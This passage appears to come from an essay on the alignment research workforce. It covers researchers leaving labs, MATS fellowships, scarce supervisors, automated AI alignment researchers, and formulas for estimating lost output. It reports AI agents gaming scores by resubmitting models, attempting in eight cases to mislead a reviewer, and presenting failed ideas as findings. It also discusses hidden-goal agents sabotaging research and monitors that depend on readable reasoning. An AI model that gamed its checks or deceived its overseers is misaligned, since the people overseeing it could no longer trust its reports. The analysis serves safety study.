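Alignment researchers also usually leave their employer rather than the field. Leike went on publishing after he left OpenAI, much as Courant and John von Neumann did after they left Germany, and several members of his team followed him. This looks like the German pattern, in which leading scientists attract others, and the organisation they leave falls behind while the one they join benefits. Such a move harms the field much less than a death does, so Roytburg and Miller's removal test on co-authors probably exaggerates the damage from it.

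The Soviet case is a warning for organisations that take in many leavers at once. Alignment has more money than it had a few years ago, so newcomers are less likely to push existing researchers out of their jobs than newcomers were in mathematics. But lab access, computing power and the time of the few people who can supervise are limited, and an influx could leave everyone with less of each.

The loss of supervisors is the most worrying similarity. Alignment is a young field, so few people in it have long experience of choosing problems and judging results, and training programmes depend on the same people for mentors. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that established leaders may help a new field, because shared methods and assumptions let researchers build on one another's work. If so, a young field might gain less than an older one from losing its leaders.

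Supervisors also take the longest to replace. A German mathematics student took more than seven years on average from first enrolment to doctorate, and then needed more time to become a good supervisor. Alignment can move faster, because many newcomers already know machine learning and can learn the rest on the job. Even so, becoming an experienced supervisor takes years, much of it spent working under other supervisors. The damage would also be slow to appear. The output of the dead life scientists' co-authors fell noticeably only after three or four years, and the German students' losses lasted for whole careers. If the departures of 2026 weakened the training of new alignment researchers, publication counts in 2027 might still look healthy.

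## Who could take over: trainees, the wider field and automated researchers

When other sciences lost experienced supervisors, the damage was slow to appear and to repair. Whether alignment research would do better depends on who is ready to take over. The candidates are people in training, machine learning researchers who now work on something else, and AI systems that do research themselves. Any of them could supply plenty of technical work, but it is much harder to find someone who can choose the right question and tell whether an answer is wrong.

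### A long queue of trainees

The best-known route into the field is MATS, which now runs three programmes a year, each pairing newcomers with established researchers for about three months. Its autumn 2026 programme paid fellows $5,000 a month, gave them another $8,000 a month for computing power and covered their housing and meals.

MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026, it made offers to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants, or 5.5% (MATS 2026). Many similar fellowships accept fewer than 3%. Still, a spring 2026 forecast put the number of people finishing technical fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, three to four times McAleese's 2025 count of technical safety researchers. If that field grows 21% a year, it adds only about 130 jobs annually. Some fellows probably attend more than one programme and others go back to finish a degree, but there are clearly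 far more trainees than posts.

According to MATS, 80% of the people who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded an organisation in the field. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research and told MATS that it "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. These figures come from recruitment notices. People good enough to get in might also have found safety jobs anyway. In its analysis of an alumni survey, MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

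Trainees can do original work. Anthropic's fellows, for instance, had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only between models built on the same base.

The people these programmes turn away are also potential replacements. Information from application forms explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the year. A coding test helped predict who got into MATS but not who did well there, partly because nearly everyone admitted had scored well, so their scores differed little. Still, selection this uncertain must reject many people who would have done as well as those it admits.

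### Too few people to train them

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations could not take on many of the juniors who wanted to join. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality falls. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need almost no supervision, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a researcher they know than to a publication list. Some interviewees said that a three-month project is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

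Newcomers most often lack "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question, keep it to a manageable size and decide when to drop it. People mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it, as with the Moscow physicists' patience with their crystals.

Junior researchers are therefore much easier to replace than senior ones. Junior research jobs are much like MacAskill's example of a charity with many nearly equal candidates. If 50 junior researchers left, organisations could probably fill most of the posts within months. Senior posts may stay empty, as 80,000 Hours has since warned.

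Losing senior people would also reduce the number of trainees. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each programme, so if 20 mentors withdrew, roughly 24 places would be lost. Many mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a dispute at one lab could reduce training across the field. Research managers, who handle planning and day-to-day problems for a mentor's team, can help the remaining mentors do more, but only slightly. In the winter of 2023–24, the median MATS mentor reported getting 10% more done because of them, and good research managers are also hard to find.

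### Switching from the rest of machine learning

Machine learning researchers outside alignment already know most of its methods, and thousands have written a paper on safety in the broad sense. Since ChatGPT made the subject famous, funding and public tests have made it easier to switch. A researcher who has never thought about deception in AI can download a test for it and try to improve a model's score the same afternoon.

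The MATS stipend is about a fifth of what OpenAI or Anthropic typically paid a few years ago, so it suits recent graduates better than people with established careers and financial commitments such as a mortgage. MATS welcomes technical people with no background in machine learning.

The managers whom MATS interviewed distinguished safety research, which tries out new ideas, from implementation, which builds those ideas into a product without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Labs usually fill implementation jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, and outsiders have no such systems to practise on. If a lab's implementation staff resigned, the lab would probably replace them with engineers from its other teams.

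Those successors might care less about the risks, and people in the field disagree about how much that matters. One critic of MATS complained in 2025 that half its recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A defender of the programme disputed this and said that most mentors now wanted people who could run experiments well. How much it matters probably depends on how much judgement the work involves, as with Coxon's and Korbak's jobs.

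Established scientists from other parts of machine learning might help most by supervising students. A professor who has supervised a dozen PhD students knows how to stop one from wasting a year, even if she has never worked on scheming. She would need to learn which problems matter in alignment, but that may take less time than training a new graduate to supervise.

### Automated researchers

At Anthropic, some former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team have pursued that team's plan for an automated alignment researcher. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude models looked for ways to train strong models under the supervision of weaker ones. Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Kirchner had come from OpenAI, and Chen was a trainee in Anthropic's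 fellowship programme.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and leaking personal information. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It would then use the method to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour and submit the model for scoring. The agents shared their results and code, so each could build on the others' work.

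The score was the share of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour that the training closed, a similar measure to the one in the weak-to-strong experiment. The researchers combined the three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. An agent therefore could not score well by improving only on the easiest tests. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

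Anthropic reports that the agents improved the models on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top methods also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven of these failures. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, which counts as experienced in such a young field. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150.

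Anthropic's most striking figure is for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the proposals of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came much closer. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

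The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so for this kind of task the agents did not seem to need an experienced person to choose a direction, although every run began with a survey of what people had already published.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score came from Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations, and the agent was trying to improve that same score. In the main experiments Petri was an independent check, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the main results.

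Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long further training, or look for damage to abilities outside their three checks. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower claim is fair, because the agents had a score to improve, and no such score exists for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

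### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from the same summer, gave the same model, Opus 4.8, a different kind of task. Agents were asked to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt. The other was about how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and access to powerful chips. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

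They rejected both. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1.

The agents' engineering was good. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They failed at deciding what to do, whereas most colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them, and presented the failures as findings.

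The agents also had plenty of criticism. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the reasons the human experts later gave, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. An experienced supervisor would have told a student to start again, but the agents had no supervisor.

The reviewers assessed only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

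Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes mostly from the task. The agents outdid people with a few years' experience when a test could score each attempt, but fell well short when success was a matter of judgement. Alignment research contains both kinds of work. About 18% of the safety research in the conference papers that Silva and Oduro collected was on alignment training, the area closest to what Chen's agents did. Automated researchers could take over part of that work now, but they could not yet take over from Kosoy or Korbak.

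### Why people still have to check

Even if the agents became much better, someone would still have to decide whether to believe them, and both the agents and the systems they study may be misaligned. An agent with hidden goals could sabotage the research to pass those goals on to its successor. The owl experiment shows one way this might happen, since harmless-looking data can pass a trait from one model to another built on the same base.

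In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even honest AI agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but wrong. People make consistent errors in judging some research tasks that have no clear standard of success, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies about a large one, or combining many results into a single estimate of risk. Because training rewards agents for work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people can't see.

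Combining results is particularly risky. If three tests each miss a scheming model one time in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot, all three will miss it one time in ten, and an assessment that treats them as independent will understate that risk a hundredfold. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share blind spots, and in Chen's study Opus 4.8 invented the methods, approved the code and judged the suspected cheating.

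That checking found 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but says future models may not. The check therefore depends on the readable reasoning that Korbak and Balesni were trying to protect when OpenAI dismissed them.

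In most sciences, a wrong result eventually causes an experiment to fail, and somebody corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error, because the experiment that exposes it could be the release of a dangerous model.

People are not reliable checkers either. They make the same kinds of error in their own research, and nobody could carefully read 1,601 methods in a few days. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. The other is to break a hard judgement into parts small enough for people to assess. Neither works well enough yet, and improving them is alignment research, so automation would be less safe to rely on if the people who do that research left.

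Automation also increases the demand for experienced people. The managers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for routine technical work and more people who have research taste and can check what AI produces. People learn those skills in junior jobs, so if AI does the routine work, the field may train fewer supervisors, who are already scarce.

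### A rough estimate of the loss

Simple formulas can give a sense of scale, using McAleese's 604 technical researchers and growth of 21% a year. They are illustrations, because nobody has measured how the output of alignment research depends on headcount. The time the field needs to regain its former size is:

years of growth lost = ln(researchers before ÷ researchers after) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

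If all 90 researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta left, the field would shrink from 604 people to 514. If it then kept growing at its old rate of 21% a year, it would take about 0.8 years to return to 604, and it would reach every later size about 0.8 years later than it otherwise would have. Losing half the field would mean a delay of about 3.6 years.

To estimate the immediate loss of output, assume that output rises with the square root of headcount, so that a field needs four times as many people to produce twice as much:

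share of output lost = 1 − √(researchers after ÷ researchers before)

This gives about 8% for the four companies and 29% for half the field. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| If output rises with | Losing the 90 at four companies | Losing half the field |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount itself | 15% | 50% |
| Square root of headcount | 8% | 29% |
| Logarithm of headcount | 3% | 11% |

The inputs are just as uncertain. If the field grew 16% a year instead of 21%, losing half of it would set it back 4.7 years. At 26%, the setback would be 3.0 years. Glass.ai's broader count of lab staff raises the companies' share to about 42%, and their departure would then set the field back 2.9 years and reduce output by 24%.

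Under the square-root formula, if half the researchers left, the rest would have to become 41% more productive to keep output the same. AI agents like Chen's might make that possible for some kinds of work. But the same tools would also have helped the people who left, so output would still be 29% lower than if they had stayed.

The formulas also treat everyone as interchangeable. Suppose half the field left, including 80% of its supervisors. If the number of newcomers the field can absorb is proportional to its number of supervisors, intake would fall from about 127 a year to about 25. The field would then grow by roughly 8% a year from the remaining 302 people, and would need more than eight years to recover instead of 3.6. The 80% is invented, but senior people have more offers from elsewhere and may well be more likely to leave.

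Access to unreleased models changes the result even more. The 8% loss is for the field as a whole, but if the 90 lab researchers left, nearly all the work that needs a lab's own models or training runs would stop at those companies until they found replacements. Outside evaluators would also lose their contacts there, and the 514 people who remained could not make up for either loss.

The formulas do not include researchers' influence within their labs. If a lab replaced every safety researcher who resigned with a competent engineer from its product teams, the headcount would not change and the estimated loss would be zero. The estimate would also be zero if all the researchers moved to a rival lab, as Leike did. In both cases, the lab would lose the people who had argued for more computing power, a longer test or wider access for METR.
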